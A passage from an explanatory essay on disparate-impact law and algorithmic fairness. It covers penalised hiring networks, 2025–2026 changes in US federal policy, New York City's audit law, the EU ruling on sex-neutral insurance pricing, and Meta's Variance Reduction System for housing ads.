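f(x) + a × g(x) + b > 0.

Suppose g(x) is 1 for women and 0 for men. The score must then exceed −b for a man and −b − a for a woman, so the two thresholds differ by *a*. On some tasks, this network made nearly the same decisions as the penalised networks. Lohaus and colleagues conclude that the penalised networks also treat people differently by sex or race and are likely to be unlawful in many American settings.

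A court might disagree. A program that reads job applications may not reconstruct sex as well as one that reads faces, where sex is easy to see. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity, and training with a penalty could count as design. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, under which even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Under that view, the penalty would be unlawful for race whatever the network had learned.

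### Changes since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority and to review pending cases and past court settlements, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). In the order, Trump also asked the Attorney General whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, the National Association of Realtors reported.

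In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations it funds. The Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June, and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). These rules implement Title VI of the 1964 Act, which the Supreme Court had already read as banning only intentional discrimination. The government therefore had a stronger legal basis for removing disparate impact here than in employment, where the statute itself provides for it. However, the government's advice has been inconsistent. The law firm Pillsbury notes that in July 2025 the Attorney General had recommended that funding recipients evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

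The main change for employment came on June 9, 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. Its opinion would keep the three-step sequence but make each step harder for the challenger.

| Step | Uniform Guidelines and earlier practice | Office of Legal Counsel |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal rates | If the whole process has an adverse impact, the employer looks for the part that causes it | The challenger must prove that a specific practice causes the gap |
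| Job-relatedness | The employer usually needs a detailed validation study | Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumed job-related, and only arbitrary ones fail |
| Alternative | The challenger shows that a less unequal practice works equally well | The same, but if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins |

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has since withdrawn much of its guidance. On June 30, it voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action and a related section of its compliance manual, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. The rule rescinding the guidelines followed on July 6, according to another law firm, Ogletree. On October 8, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind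 Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). By late October, it had also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The four-fifths guideline was still formally in effect in October 2026, although the government considered it unconstitutional. Its recordkeeping requirement also remained. Two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion, the White House office that reviews paperwork requirements renewed it until June 2029, as DirectEmployers (2026) reported.

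Other sources of data are disappearing. In July, the EEOC proposed to end the annual reports in which private employers with at least 100 workers count their staff by race and sex (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*). These reports cover the people a firm employs, not those it rejected, so nobody can calculate selection rates from them. Weinberg's *News & Commentary* (2026) reports that in November the EEOC also stopped requiring federal agencies to report workforce data by race, national origin and sex. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, said that the government should not rely on group outcomes to treat workers differently. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic commissioner, accused the majority of taking a "see no evil, hear no evil" approach.

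The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has gone further by removing disparate impact from its regulation on equal credit opportunity, which had included an "effects test" since 1977. The bureau published the rule making this change on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026).

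In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulation and leaving the question to the courts. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), and no agency can overturn that decision.

None of this changes the text of Title VII. Husch Blackwell stresses that the Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts and that rejected applicants can still sue. An employer that stops checking its selection rates faces less risk from the federal government but could still lose a private suit.

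### The arguments on each side

The government's main argument is that almost every requirement excludes some group more than others, so an employer who has to justify each one may find it easier to hire by quota. The Office of Legal Counsel also objects to the cost of justification, and counts 34 "essential" items in the report for one type of validation study. The incentive to hire by quota does exist in principle. The firm in the hiring example can meet the four-fifths guideline by moving 45 jobs from group 0 to group 1, and it has a reason to do this if a validation study would cost more than hiring 45 worse workers.

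But *Ricci* already makes such a swap risky when race is the reason for it. According to Husch Blackwell, a group of former EEOC leaders also replied that the Justice Department had identified no evidence that employers respond this way. They argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, since even the original text covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities.

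The Office of Legal Counsel also draws on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read a voting-law ban on discriminatory results as applying only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. But the former EEOC leaders consider a case about electoral districts a poor guide to employment law.

The presumption that common requirements are job-related is the hardest part of the opinion to reconcile with *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel lists high-school graduation among these requirements, though the Supreme Court struck down that requirement at Duke Power. The Office attributes the ruling to the serious risk that Duke Power had meant to discriminate, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair reading of the company's history, but the Court accepted the lower courts'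 finding of no discriminatory intent and still ruled against the company.

The outcome matters a great deal when labels are biased, because a firm may use a program trained on unfair ratings without intending to discriminate. If a plausible link to the job is a sufficient defence, a rejected applicant will struggle to challenge such a program under Title VII. The former EEOC leaders call disparate impact one of the few legal protections against untested hiring software.

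### State and city rules

New York City has the clearest remaining requirement to publish selection rates. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Every year, an independent auditor must calculate each group's selection rate and divide it by the highest group rate, separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the software produces scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer has to publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so a firm with a ratio of 0.3 can comply.

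Few employers seem to publish their audit reports. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found reports from only 18. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in decisions for the law to apply.

Other state laws require different information. Jackson Lewis, a law firm, lists pay reports in California and Illinois and workforce reports in Massachusetts, none of which include selection rates. Since January 2026, Illinois has also barred employers from using artificial intelligence in ways that have a discriminatory effect. This keeps disparate impact in force there but doesn't require anyone to publish a ratio.

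### Insurance prices in Europe

European law also lets an employer justify a neutral rule that disadvantages one group if the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The law leaves somewhat more room to favour a disadvantaged group. In *Marschall* (1997), for example, the European Court of Justice accepted a preference for equally qualified women in jobs where they were under-represented, as long as the employer considered each candidate individually. The same court banned insurers from using a protected attribute even though it predicts the target.

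A 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let countries permit different prices where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged the exception. In 2011, the court struck it down because it had no time limit and so worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment. The ruling applied to new contracts from December 21, 2012.

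The court treated sex as morally irrelevant to the price, though it did not deny that young men have more accidents or that women live longer. The US Supreme Court had reached a similar result for workplace pensions in 1978, when it stopped Los Angeles from charging female employees almost 15% more than men because women live longer.

Ignoring sex does not produce parity. The European Commission's guidelines let insurers keep using factors that predict risk in their own right, such as engine size, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars.

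The gap between men's and women's average car insurance premiums widened in Britain. According to the price-comparison site Confused.com, men paid about £27 a year more than women in 2012 and about £101 more by early 2017. The ruling may not have caused this, because premiums and the mix of customers also changed over those years.

The economist Stephen McDonald found one possible reason by comparing British quotes from before and after the change. For young drivers, quotes in female-dominated occupations fell relative to those in male-dominated ones. Insurers seem to have recovered some of the information about sex from people's occupations, which served as a redundant encoding of it. A male nurse would then pay less because of his occupation, and a female plasterer would pay more.

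### Meta's housing advertisements

The Variance Reduction System at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a rare large system that aims directly at something close to parity. The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that the way it chose who saw housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. In the settlement, Meta agreed to build a system that would bring the demographic makeup of the people who saw each advertisement closer to that of its eligible audience, the users who fit the advertiser's targeting choices.

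The system began running in January 2023. Once enough people have seen a housing advertisement, it compares the mix of viewers by sex and estimated race with the mix in the eligible audience. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy. If the two mixes differ, the system raises or lowers the advertisement's bid in the automatic auctions that decide what each user sees. Meta says the part that adjusts the bids does not receive an individual's sex or estimated race, so it presumably relies on other information about the user, much as the penalised networks did.

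The settlement measured the remaining difference by the share of views that would have to move between groups for the two mixes to match. By the end of 2023, Meta had to bring this share down to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements when comparing by sex, and for 81.0% when comparing by estimated race. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that audited the system, confirmed in its early reports that Meta had met its targets.

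The targets allow larger disparities than they appear to. If women are half of the eligible audience, an advertisement passes with 40% of its views going to women and 60% to men. Women's exposure rate is then 67% of men's, which would fail the four-fifths guideline. If one of two groups is a tenth of the audience, an advertisement could pass without reaching anyone in that group.

Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying real advertisements, and reported in 2025 that it reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person. They pointed out that the settlement's figures are based on views instead of individuals, so showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few women can improve them. Meta can also meet the target by levelling down, which means showing an advertisement less often to the group that saw it more. The researchers' alternative,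 which divided the budget between groups, reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

The settlement was due to expire on June 27, 2026. Unless the court extended it, Meta has since been free to decide whether to keep the system. The Justice Department is unlikely to demand another, because its lawyers now regard neutral steps taken to change a racial balance as discrimination.
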